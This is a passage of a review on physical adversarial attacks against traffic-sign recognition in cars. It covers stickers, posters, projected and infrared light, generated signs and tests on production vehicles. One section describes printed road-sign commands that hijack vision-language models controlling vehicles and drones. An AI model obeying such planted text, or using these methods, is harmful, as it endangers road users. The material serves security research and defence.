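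Suppose one pattern raises the loss for the true label to 3.0 when the camera is 5 metres away but leaves it at 0.1 at 10, 15 and 20 metres. Another raises it to 1.2 at all four distances. An attack computed only at 5 metres would produce the first pattern, which fails at the other distances. EOT would produce the second because its average loss is higher, at 1.2 compared with about 0.83. The second pattern lowers the probability of the true label to about 0.30 at every distance.

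Athalye and colleagues first tested the method in simulation on a standard ImageNet classifier. They altered each of 1,000 photographs to make the classifier give it a random wrong label. The classifier gave that label in 96.4% of random views, and its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 0.9%. They also tested 200 simulated solid objects, on which they could change only the surface colouring, and the classifier gave the chosen label in 83.4% of views.

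They then 3D-printed an altered turtle and an altered baseball and took 100 photographs of each from many directions. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82% of the photographs and recognised it as a turtle in 2%. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59% and got it right in 10%. It recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

An attack that has to work across more kinds of view generally needs a larger perturbation. By the paper's measure of colour difference per pixel, the simulated solid objects needed changes about 100 times as large as the flat photographs did. The attacker also has to guess which views will occur. Athalye and colleagues point out that nobody can exactly reproduce the real range of physical conditions, so the attack depends on how well the simulated range approximates it.

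### Poster and sticker tests on real signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, adapted the idea to road signs. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, looks for one perturbation δ that will

minimise λ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + E[ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y* ) ]

The last term serves the same purpose as EOT. It averages J, the loss for the wrong label y*, over many pictures xᵢ of the sign. Some are real photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, because simulated changes may miss physical effects. Tᵢ turns and scales the perturbation to match the sign in each picture.

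M is the mask, a grid of zeros and ones that confines the perturbation to a permitted area on the sign. The attacker can shape this area like something people expect to see on a sign, such as graffiti. The weight λ sets how strongly the method favours small changes.

The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a printer can't produce. For each colour in the perturbation, it multiplies together the distances to all the printable colours, then adds up these products. A colour that matches any printable one therefore adds nothing to the score. If a printer could make only two shades of grey, at 0.2 and 0.8, a perturbation value of 0.2 would add 0 × 0.6 = 0, while a value of 0.5 would add 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

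Eykholt and colleagues attacked two classifiers they had built. LISA-CNN is a small network that recognises 17 common American signs, with 91% accuracy on its test set. GTSRB-CNN recognises German signs, with American stop signs substituted for the German ones, and has 95.7% accuracy. In the stationary tests, they photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. In the driving tests, they filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 miles an hour and classified every tenth frame.

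| Alteration | Classifier | Chosen wrong label | Success, stationary | Success, from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster of an altered stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Poster of an altered right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.3% | Not reported |
| Graffiti-like stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Abstract-art stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
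| Abstract-art stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

The paper's abstract gives two of these figures, 100% in the laboratory and 84.8% of frames from a moving vehicle, and later work often repeats them. Both come from testing one alteration, the abstract-art stickers, on one classifier, LISA-CNN. The laboratory figure is based on 15 pictures. Even if their positions were a random sample, 15 successes out of 15 would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. Some successes were also narrow. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31.

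The table counts only misreadings that gave the label the attacker wanted, so it can understate the harm. LISA-CNN misread the right-turn sign from all 15 positions but labeled it "stop" from only 11. The graffiti-like stickers were a weaker attack by either count, since the classifier still labeled the stop sign correctly from four positions.

Eykholt and colleagues cropped each picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they repeated the abstract-art test with partly random crops, the share of pictures given the attacker's chosen label fell from 100% to 70% on LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still misclassified 90% and 100% of the pictures, respectively, so imprecise cropping reduced the attacker's control over the label more than it reduced errors overall.

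These attacks were all white-box, and Eykholt and colleagues left black-box attacks as an open question. The method also worked on a much larger network, Inception-v3, which labelled a microwave oven with one sticker on it as a phone from nine of ten positions.

### The objection from moving cameras and detectors

In July 2017, the month both of these papers first appeared, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a moving camera would defeat such attacks. They reasoned that a perturbation might work from one distance, but a car's camera captures the sign from many distances, and a simple majority vote over the frames would give the right answer.

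The researchers computed perturbations with three standard methods, printed the altered stop signs on office paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, to imitate a full-sized sign several metres away. At 0.5 metres, the YOLO detector found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by a many-step attack. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. The researchers also drove a car towards larger printed signs. The detector rarely misread these, and in one case it reported a sports ball for two frames before correctly identifying the sign again.

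We can learn little about EOT or RP2 from these tests, because the three methods optimised each perturbation for a single view. The result at 1.5 metres is also hard to interpret because the detector missed 72% of the unaltered signs. Distance did not always weaken the attack. One perturbation, which Lu and colleagues had computed on a sign classifier, reduced detection from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres but from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. They suggested that its coarser pattern was easier for the camera to pick up from further away, an effect that an attacker using EOT would aim for.

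Their second paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, made a better argument. In October 2017, the team ran YOLO and a second detector, Faster R-CNN, on the RP2 photographs and videos themselves. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. The paper gives several reasons why a hand-cropped classifier is a poor substitute for a detector:

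- Cropping closely to the sign and resizing the result removes most of the effect of distance and angle before the classifier sees anything.
- The RP2 classifiers worked on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, where a few altered pixels carry more weight. YOLO draws on a larger area for each prediction.
- A detector places its own box and seldom places it exactly, so the pattern lands in a different part of the box each time.
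- A detector also sees what surrounds the sign, and the surroundings may help it.

By the usual standard, a predicted box is good enough if its overlap with the true box is at least half the total area the two cover. Two equal squares still meet that standard when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. An adversarial pattern would also have to tolerate shifts of that size.

The four researchers had claimed only that nobody had yet shown that detectors could be fooled, not that detectors were immune. Within two months, three of them described in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* physical stop signs they had built that fooled both detectors, though the signs needed large perturbations. Eykholt's group followed in 2018 with an improved version of RP2.

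### Hiding and appearing attacks on detectors

In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied whether attacks on detectors would last over a car's whole approach. They designed hiding attacks, which stop a detector from finding a real stop sign, and appearing attacks, in which a poster makes it report a stop sign that isn't there. They computed both with full access to the detector. For the hiding attack, they disturbed the detector's internal features as well as its final output, and simulated the sign in front of realistic street backgrounds. For the appearing attack, they combined one pattern for long distances with another for short ones.

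The abstract gives a success rate of "up to 92.4%" at distances of 1 to 25 metres. This is the share of video frames in which the YOLO v3 detector missed the altered sign indoors. Outdoors, it missed the sign in 53% of frames. Faster R-CNN missed it in 75.1% of frames indoors and 67% outdoors.

Zhao and colleagues traced much of the difference to the sign's surroundings. Detectors learn from photographs in which stop signs are outdoors on poles, and both detectors were easier to fool when the sign had no pole. Without one, YOLO v3 missed the sign in every indoor frame and in 76.6% of outdoor frames. This supports the 2017 argument that context helps a detector, though not enough to stop the attack.

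They also filmed the signs with a smartphone from a car travelling at 6 and 30 kilometres an hour, on a straight road and at a crossroads. The hiding attack worked in 60% to 75% of frames and the appearing attack in 63% to 81%. The paper's conclusion reports a rate of over 72% at 30 kilometres an hour, but its results include 60% for the hiding attack at the crossroads.

The hiding attack worked better from farther away, succeeding in an average of 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres and 70% at 10 to 15 metres, because a detector recognises a nearby sign more easily. The appearing attack worked best close up, where the camera could record its pattern in detail. For a stop sign, missing it at long range is the greater danger. Zhao and colleagues cite a braking distance of 20 metres for a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour on a dry road, so a car at that speed cannot stop in time if its detector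 first finds the sign at 10 metres.

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, added blur and changes of resolution to the simulated views, and tested four kinds of attack on YOLO v5, a newer detector they had trained on Chinese road signs. The first results column below comes from a car moving at 20 to 30 kilometres an hour on a sunny day. The other columns come from a separate test that used the same patterns as transfer attacks on four other detectors.

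| Attack | YOLO v5, moving car | Faster R-CNN | SSD | RetinaNet | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 96.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 71.0% | 97.6% |
| Appearing | 60.5% | 54.7% | 28.2% | 11.9% | 19.7% |
| Any wrong label | 90.5% | 99.8% | 100% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| Chosen wrong label | 92.9% | 58.6% | 46.4% | 2.0% | 0% |

The attack that aims for a chosen wrong label made a 40 limit read as 60. It was among the most effective against the detector it was designed for, but nearly useless against two of the others. Jia and colleagues explain that a pattern can hide a sign or cause any wrong label just by destroying the features a detector uses, but that the other two attacks have to imitate the features of a particular sign, and different detectors use different features. An outsider who doesn't know which detector a car uses would therefore find it much easier to make the detector miss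 a sign than misread it as a higher speed limit.

Success rates also varied widely during the approach, which the overall averages don't show. The hiding attack's success rate fell to 50% at some combinations of distance and angle on a cloudy day. By day, the appearing attack rarely worked beyond 25 metres. At night, reflections from the sign reduced the hiding attack's success rate to below 70% at some distances, and the attack for a chosen label rarely worked within 10 metres.

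The two studies partly answer the 2017 objection by showing that one alteration can mislead a detector in most frames as a car approaches a sign. But the success rates are per frame, and a car's response depends on how its software combines frames. At 30 kilometres an hour, a car covers 25 metres in 3 seconds, or 90 frames at 30 frames a second. A hiding attack that works in 72% of them still leaves about 25 frames in which the detector finds the sign. The majority vote that Lu and colleagues proposed would miss the sign, while a system that remembers a sign after a few correct detections would report it. Jia and colleagues briefly tried two of their attacks on a 2021 car, which did not display the correct limit, but a claim about cars in general needs a wider test.

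### Projected light, shadow and infrared

An attacker can also change the light that reaches the camera without altering the sign itself. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks that use projectors, lasers, neon light, reflected light and shadows. As with a sticker, a bright or dark area on the sign changes the pixel values, and the attacker searches for the arrangement that most misleads the classifier. Light leaves no trace once it is gone, but Ji and colleagues note that these attacks need special equipment and suitable lighting, and are much less effective against defences that look for their optical signatures. According to Jia and colleagues, one projector attack had been tested only indoors.

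Infrared light also helps an attacker because people can't see it, while many camera sensors record near-infrared light as red, purple or magenta. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, a 2026 study from the Technical University of Munich, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues used this effect to build a display from small infrared lights on spinning blades. A camera whose exposure lasts at least one full turn records a patch of solid colour over the sign. A person sees the sign through the blades, which turn too fast to notice easily. The attacker can switch the lights on and off by remote control.

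This is a black-box attack in the sense that it needs no gradient. The researchers pasted pictures of the display onto a photograph of the sign in many simulated positions, ran a classifier on each and counted the errors. They then set up the real display and filmed it for 30 seconds at each distance. Their study covers 12 models: seven classifiers trained on German road signs, three trained on general photographs, and two detectors. For two of the sign classifiers, ResNet-50 and a small ConvNeXt, the share of misread frames with the simpler of two light patterns was:

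| Sign | Classifier | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop | ConvNeXt | 40.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 km/h limit | ResNet-50 | 3.3% | 76.7% | 100% | 56.0% |
| 30 km/h limit | ConvNeXt | 4.1% | 83.5% | 100% | 100% |

With the lights off and the blades still turning, both classifiers read every frame correctly, so the infrared light caused the errors. The most common wrong answer was "no vehicles". The simulation had searched only for positions that caused an error of any kind, and it did not reliably predict which error the real display would cause.

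The high error rates for the speed-limit sign matter less than they seem to, because both classifiers recovered at 5 metres. A car can still apply a speed limit that it reads just before passing the sign, but it can't stop in time if it recognises a stop sign that late. At night, however, with car headlights on the sign, ResNet-50 still misread the speed limit in every frame at 5 metres, and ConvNeXt did so in 87.9% of frames. The second light pattern was less reliable, and with the stop sign at 15 metres it fooled ConvNeXt in only 0.2% of night frames.

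The attack is limited to dim light and to cameras without an infrared filter. Cameras use short exposures in daylight, and for an exposure of a thousandth of a second, the blades would have to turn 1,000 times a second. Kühr and colleagues therefore did not test in bright daylight and describe the attack as one for dawn or night. They used a camera module without an infrared filter and say that some driver-assistance systems already use infrared-sensitive cameras to see at night. The finding is relevant to those systems, but adding a filter is a simple remedy for cameras that don't need infrared. The cameras in the tests were stationary, and no vehicle acted on the classifications.

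### Edge patches and generated signs

Stickers work best when they cover the digits or the arrow, but drivers look there too and may notice them. Ji and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by confining the patch to the edge of the sign, which leaves the symbol readable. They generate the patch with a neural network whose training loss has one part for misleading the classifier and terms for colour, texture and fine detail that are meant to make the patch blend with the surrounding sign.

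They report a success rate of "up to 90%" on Chinese road signs, which is the best case and not an average, and some transfer between four network designs. Like RP2, this work concerns classifiers, so the objections Lu and colleagues raised against RP2 about cropping and box placement apply here too. An inspection that checks only whether the symbol is legible would pass a sign altered this way.

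An appearing attack doesn't require the attacker to touch a road sign. *Rogue Signs* (2018) describes altering harmless signs and advertisements so that a classifier reads them as traffic signs while a passer-by sees an ordinary logo. It reports success rates above 95% both on screen and in drive-by tests with printed copies. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written description, to the same kind of attack.

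A pixel-by-pixel search can end in any pattern of colours, and many of these look like noise. An image generator mostly produces pictures of recognisable things, so an attacker can search its output for a picture that people take for an ordinary poster and a detector takes for a sign. As with any transfer attack, only testing can show whether the picture works on a given detector, and Jia and colleagues' results show that appearing attacks can transfer badly.

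### Printed commands that a model obeys

An attacker can also put written instructions to the model on a sign. The 2025 CHAI study ("command hijacking against embodied AI") placed such instructions in view of vision-language models that control vehicles and drones. These models read text in the image and may follow it as if it came from their operator.

Unlike the attacks above on classifiers and detectors, which exploit patterns that mean nothing to people, a printed command works on a model that interprets the words much as a person would. A sign classifier cannot follow a written command because it can only choose from its list of labels. Adversarial training against small perturbations does not address printed commands, because the model reads the sign correctly but wrongly treats the text as an instruction to follow.

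CHAI reports a success rate of 81.8% on DriveLM, a driving benchmark in which a model answers questions about road scenes. This part of the study was simulated: the researchers added the command signs to pictures of road scenes by computer. The figure measures how often a model's answer changed, so it can't be compared with the per-frame success rates for stickers. It also doesn't apply to cars whose sign recognition uses an ordinary detector.

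### How visible each alteration is

None of these alterations is imperceptible in the way a perturbation within 8/255 is, though infrared light is a partial exception. They differ in what a person would notice and whether it would seem suspicious.

| Alteration | What a person would see |
|---|---|
| Full poster (RP2) | A stop sign that looks faded |
| Stickers (RP2) | Graffiti or abstract shapes on a readable sign |
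| Hiding patches (Zhao and colleagues) | Patches over about a fifth to a quarter of the sign |
| Appearing posters and altered advertisements | A separate poster or logo, with every real sign intact |
| Edge patches | A readable symbol with a slightly changed border |
| Projected light, lasers and shadows | Light or shade on the sign while the attack lasts |
| Infrared display | No light, but a device with spinning blades at the sign |
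| Printed commands | A legible sentence |

Researchers judge the same alteration differently. Eykholt and colleagues wrote that their stickers would "hide in the human psyche", because people are used to vandalised signs and ignore them. Kühr and colleagues list this attack, RP2, as lacking stealth, since anyone can see the stickers. Both descriptions are right, because people can see the stickers without finding them suspicious. Each team also has a reason to describe its own attack as the less noticeable one. Eykholt and colleagues argue from everyday experience and did not measure how many drivers or road workers would report such a sign.

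Ji and colleagues point out that an attacker has to put up a patch in advance and leave it there, so many people pass it before and after it does any harm. A projector or an infrared display exposes the attacker to discovery for a shorter time, but requires equipment near the road. An inspection crew could find a sticker on its next round, but would probably find nothing after an attack with light. In that case, the vehicle's camera recording may be the only evidence, if the vehicle keeps it.

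## Testing whether an altered sign affects the whole vehicle

A detector's mistake on an altered sign matters only if it affects the driver or the brakes. Before that happens, a car's software may store the sign, show it on the dashboard, compare it with a map or another sensor's data, and use it to set the speed. An attack that misleads the detector in most frames can fail at any of these stages, but a false sign detected for half a second may be enough to stop the car.

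### From camera frame to driver

| Stage | What happens there | What could stop an error |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | It records the sign repeatedly as the car approaches | A change of distance, angle or light that spoils the attack |
| Detector | It finds and labels signs in each frame | A more robust model |
| Memory | The software keeps a detected sign until the car has passed it | One correct detection of a hidden sign |
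| Display | The dashboard shows the sign | A driver who compares it with the road |
| Map check | The software compares the sign with a record of known signs | A record of the hidden sign, or no record of the false one |
| Other sensors | Radar or similar sensors measure distance and shape | The lack of a solid object where the camera shows a sign |
| Control | The software sets the speed or brakes | A limit on sudden changes, or a request for confirmation |
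| Driver | A person watches the road | Braking or taking over |

Many cars lack some of these stages. Wang and colleagues read the manuals and websites of the 13 car brands that use cameras to recognize traffic signs. For 12 of them, they found no mention of any other source of sign information. Those cars may still use maps, but a buyer can't assume that they do. In 2020, Arkansas Online quoted a company statement that autonomous vehicles would use crowd-sourced maps as well as sensing.

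A map may list a stop sign that stickers have hidden, but it won't list a temporary speed limit at roadworks, so a car that ignored every unlisted sign would ignore some real ones. Depth sensors can reveal that a projected sign has no solid surface, but a real sign with stickers on it still has the right shape and position.

### Thirty combinations on four production cars

Wang and colleagues tested hiding attacks on four anonymized car models from 2023 and 2024. They chose the three published attacks that had already transferred between detection models in physical tests: RP2, the hiding attack by Zhao and colleagues (SIB), and the one by Jia and colleagues (FTE). They computed each attack on two publicly available detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and printed the results for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign.

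One car could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limits, and one could read both. With three attacks and two detectors, these five pairs of car and sign made 30 combinations, and the researchers drove each one three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which for a stop sign means before the car passes it. The cars did not display a speed limit until they were about halfway past the sign.

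| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations tested on cars | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 10 | 1 |
| SIB (Zhao and colleagues) | 46.1% | 10 | 1 |
| FTE (Jia and colleagues) | 89.8% | 10 | 0 |
| All three | 51.6% | 30 | 2 (6.67%) |

Both successful combinations involved the stop sign and the car that could read both kinds of sign. RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLO v5 each hid the sign in all three runs. The other 28 combinations failed every time, including all the speed limit tests. The cars displayed the unaltered signs in all 15 runs.

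Poor copies of the attacks probably don't explain the failures. None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. Against the detectors used in the original papers, the rebuilt versions succeeded in 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of cases, compared with published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%.

The rate fell from 51.6% to 6.67% partly because the researchers counted different things. The original papers counted frames in which a research model missed the sign, while Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches in which a car failed to display it. The 6.67% is also an average over the combinations they chose, so the chance of fooling a particular car may be very different. An attacker needs only one pattern that works, and on the vulnerable car, two of the six stop-sign patterns worked every time.

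Three runs per combination are too few to show that an attack doesn't work. An attack with a 63% success rate would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so three failures rule out only success rates above about 63%, at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, three successes are compatible with a success rate as low as about 37%.

Wang and colleagues reply that the car had many chances to detect the sign in each run, yet the three results never differed, so a few more runs would probably not change them. They add that the two earlier teams to test a production car tried each attack only once. Testing one car took over two hours, and thirty runs per combination would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change. The matching results are a good reason to expect repeated runs under the same conditions to agree, but they are little evidence about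 other conditions.

The researchers drove only at 5 mph, the speed limit on the roof of the parking structure where they worked, and only on sunny afternoons between 1 and 4 pm. These tests don't show whether the attacks would work at dusk or at night.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes all sales by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four. If the untested brand is the largest of the five, the four tested brands account for about 19%. Other models from a tested brand may also use a different camera or software.

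### What the cars remember

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a real sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past where the sign had stood. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present after 60 seconds in every run. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections of the same object across frames, typically keeps an object for no more than three seconds.

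Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization, because the sign is cleared from the car's memory when the car passes a particular place rather than after a set time. This makes sense for ordinary driving, since a lorry may block the camera's view of a stop sign but the driver still has to stop.

Memory makes hiding attacks harder, since a single detection can defeat them, and makes appearing attacks easier for the same reason. Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major cause of the low success rate on cars, but their results show that it isn't the only cause. The one car without this memory withstood all six stop-sign patterns, while the car that two patterns fooled does have it. Covering 50 metres at 5 mph takes about 22 seconds, so those two patterns must have kept the vulnerable car from storing the sign for most of the approach.

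The researchers could not inspect the software to find out why that car was more vulnerable than many research models. They suggest that its manufacturer may have made the detector more cautious to avoid false alarms, or that manufacturers are slow to adopt newer models.

### From success per frame to success per approach

Wang and colleagues then worked out how memory changes an attack's success rate. Suppose a detector can recognise a sign from a distance d, the car travels at speed v, and the software needs the sign in view for a time t before it stores it. The car covers a distance vt in that time, so the approach contains

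m = d / (vt)

chances to store the sign. With d = 30 metres, v = 30 mph (13.4 metres a second) and t = 0.5 seconds, m is about 4.5.

A hiding attack must work at every chance, and an appearing attack needs to work only once. If the attack works with probability f at each chance, independently of the others, then

probability of hiding a sign for the whole approach = fᵐ

probability of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

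If the system has ten chances to detect a sign during an approach, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance hides the sign in about 35% of approaches (0.9¹⁰). An appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each chance produces a false sign in about 65% of approaches (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

In practice, f changes with distance. Researchers therefore divide the approach into n equal segments and measure a success rate fᵢ in each one. A segment is d/n long and so contains d/(nvt) chances. Multiplying over all the segments gives the two measures in the paper:

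SysHA = f₁^(d/nvt) × f₂^(d/nvt) × … × fₙ^(d/nvt)

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(d/nvt) × (1 − f₂)^(d/nvt) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(d/nvt)

SysHA is the system-level success rate of a hiding attack, and SysAA is the rate for an appearing attack. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car's approach split into two segments. An attack that always fails in one segment and always works in the other has an average success rate of 50%. At the system level, a hiding attack with this pattern never succeeds, because the car stores the sign in the segment where the attack fails, but an appearing attack always succeeds.

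If both attacks have the same success rate in each segment, SysAA can never be lower than SysHA, because an attack that works at every chance has also worked at least once. With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, for example, the hiding attack succeeds in 3.1% of approaches and the appearing attack in 96.9%.

Wang and colleagues applied SysHA to new outdoor measurements of the three hiding attacks. They averaged the results over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. They didn't know the true storage time, so they also averaged over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. The transfer figures are averages over six detectors.

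| Hiding attack | White-box, per frame | White-box, per approach | Transfer, per frame | Transfer, per approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The figures for each approach are calculations from research detectors, not observations from a car. Still, the transfer average of 12.6% is much closer to the 6.67% from the real cars than the original papers' 51.6% is.

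A hiding attack can fail because it is weak in one distance range. In the white-box test, RP2 hid the sign in at least 99.9% of frames between 20 and 30 metres but in only 10% between 5 and 10 metres. Success also depends heavily on how long the car needs to store a sign, which is unknown. At 30 mph, the formula gives RP2 a success rate of about 15% if storage takes one second and about 2% if it takes half a second.

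Accounting for the vehicle's memory reverses the ranking of Zhao and colleagues' hiding and appearing attacks. The hiding attack looked stronger when success was measured per frame. Measured per approach, the appearing attack succeeded 87.6% of the time in the white-box test and 64.2% by transfer, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for the hiding attack. Refining an appearing attack may then add little to its success per approach. When Wang and colleagues added Zhao and colleagues' combination of a long-distance and a short-distance pattern to RP2, the average success rate per frame rose from under 70% to over 80%, but the rate per approach rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

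### How far to trust the formula

The multiplication assumes that the chances are independent, but they involve the same sign, the same camera and nearly the same light. If they were perfectly correlated, the ten-chance hiding attack would work in 90% of approaches instead of 35%, and the appearing attack in 10% instead of 65%. The true figures probably lie in between. The real cars gave the same result in all three runs of every combination, which suggests that the outcome depends more on the particular sign and car than on luck in each frame.

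The formula also suggests that the slow driving made the hiding attacks look weaker. A car takes 13.4 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph, compared with 2.2 seconds at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to store a sign and the attack has a 90% chance of preventing this each second, it hides the sign in about 24% of approaches at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph. Higher speeds also blur the camera's picture, which could help or hinder an attack, so only tests at road speed can show whether the attacks work better there.

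A more serious problem is that SysHA counts a hiding attack as a failure even if the car detects the stop sign only just before reaching it. Zhao and colleagues say a car needs 20 metres to brake from 60 kilometres an hour, which implies about 13 metres from 30 mph, excluding the driver's reaction time. If we count only detections at least 15 metres away, RP2's white-box success rate at 30 mph rises from 2–15% to 73–85% for the same two storage times. An attack that looks ineffective by the paper's measure could therefore still delay a stop-sign warning until the car can't stop in time.

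Neither formula covers an attack that changes one sign into another. Wang and colleagues explain that the result would depend on whether a new reading replaces the stored one. If it does, the car displays the speed limit from the last reading before the sign. Otherwise, it displays the limit from the first reading. They leave the question to later work.

Manufacturers could require several detections before the software stores a sign, but this would make appearing attacks less effective and hiding attacks more effective. With the same ten independent chances and three required detections instead of one, an appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each chance would produce a false sign in about 7% of approaches, down from 65%. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance would hide a real sign in about 93% of approaches, up from 35%. A map or another source of information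 could help against both attacks.

### False signs on the dashboard

Wang and colleagues' tests on cars covered only hiding attacks. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, a later study involving two of the same researchers, tested the prediction about false signs. The team drove two production cars past its computer-generated posters ten times for each scenario, on a sunny afternoon, with the poster either straight ahead or to one side. Between runs, they moved each car away and made sure the sign was no longer stored in its memory.

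The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. The sign was a 5 km/h speed limit or, on one of the cars, a "Children Crossing" warning. This fits the prediction that memory favours appearing attacks, but the 97% and 6.67% figures aren't directly comparable because the attack method and the kinds of sign also differed. The researchers judged success by the display, so the result doesn't show that either car slowed down.

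The researchers tested the effect on driving only in simulation. A simulated car stopped for the new poster's false stop sign in all ten runs, but in none of the ten runs for each of three older versions of the attack. The researchers attribute this to the car recognising the new poster from much further away, which gave it time to react. Against real detectors, the false stop sign succeeded in 85.4% of frames in sunshine and 47.8% at night. They argue that memory would raise the night-time figure to 100% per approach, but they didn't report a night test on a production car.

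The posters did not fool most people. Among 121 participants, 21% thought the picture showed a real sign, compared with 90% for an actual one. Only 41% thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life, so most people might find it odd on a roadside, if they noticed it at all.

### Tests in which the car acted on the error

In February 2020, the security company McAfee reported that altered speed limit signs had made two Tesla models from 2016 read a 35 mph limit as 85. Its researchers started with stickers computed to fool their own classifier, and these also fooled the Mobileye camera in the cars. They then removed stickers one by one and found that a single short strip of black tape was enough. Many people who saw the sign did not notice the change.

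The error also affected the car's speed, because these cars had a cruise control feature that could adopt the speed limit the camera had read. When the driver double-tapped a lever to start the feature, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. The researchers braked well before it reached that speed, and Fortune (2020) reported that no one was hurt. The test showed that one misread sign could pass through memory, display and control without a check, leaving the driver as the last safeguard.

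The tape result also shows that an attacker may not need a gradient. McAfee's team needed carefully computed stickers to fool its own webcam classifier, but the much cruder tape fooled the commercial camera.

McAfee's findings apply to an old system. Tesla stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, and in 2020 its newest cars did not seem to read traffic signs at all. McAfee also tested a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera and could not reproduce the error, though it called this testing "very limited". Tesla was fitting sign recognition again by 2023, since that year's Model 3 is among the five candidate cars listed by Wang and colleagues. The 2020 test can't show whether this newer Tesla system has the same weakness.

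In *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) inserted an image of a stop sign into half a second of an ordinary advertisement and played it on a television beside a university road, as a stand-in for a digital billboard. A Tesla Model X with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on stopped in the middle of the road. The car's depth sensors had detected no sign, but the software relied on the camera.

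In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues reported related tests on two versions of the Tesla hardware and on the Mobileye 630, an add-on device that warns the driver but doesn't control the car. A projected image of a pedestrian made the Tesla brake, and projected road signs made the Mobileye device give false warnings. They believe that Tesla chose to be "better safe than sorry" when the sensors gave conflicting readings. That policy is reasonable for a pedestrian, whom the car must not hit even if the radar misses them. It is less obviously right for a stop sign, since an unnecessary stop in fast traffic can also be dangerous.

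According to the researchers, quoted in Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, Mobileye replied that there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw", because its device had correctly reported a street sign when shown an image of one. Mobileye's reply fairly describes the detector, whose job is to recognise signs, but a driver needs to know whether a sign applies to the road, and an image in an advertisement doesn't. Tesla declined to comment on the findings, partly because some of the tests had used an experimental stop-sign feature.

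Nassi and colleagues also proposed a defense that needs only the camera. It uses four small neural networks to examine a detected object's light, surroundings, surface and depth, then combines their outputs into a score used to classify the object as real or fake. On the team's test data, the system caught 99.4% of the projected or displayed objects without rejecting any real objects. It targets images that lack depth, so it might not catch a sticker on a real sign.

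### Attacks on public roads and the knocked-over sign

Researchers staged all of these demonstrations. In January 2020, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) wrote that attacks of this kind had "not yet been encountered in the wild", which they attributed to the risk that an attacker would be identified. That statement is more than six years old and doesn't cover later years. A lack of reports would also be weak evidence that no attacks had occurred, because a driver whose car brakes for no visible reason may blame a fault. McAfee concluded that harm was feasible but that its work was "highly academic" at the time.

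*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, by Justin Gilmer and four co-authors, including Ian Goodfellow, argues that an attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign would have little reason to compute a perturbation. Knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it takes no expertise and works at every distance and angle, against every model. The paper adds that signs also blow down or go missing, and that people wear shirts with road signs printed on them. A self-driving car has to cope with all of this anyway, so its designers must build a control system that stays safe when sign detection fails.

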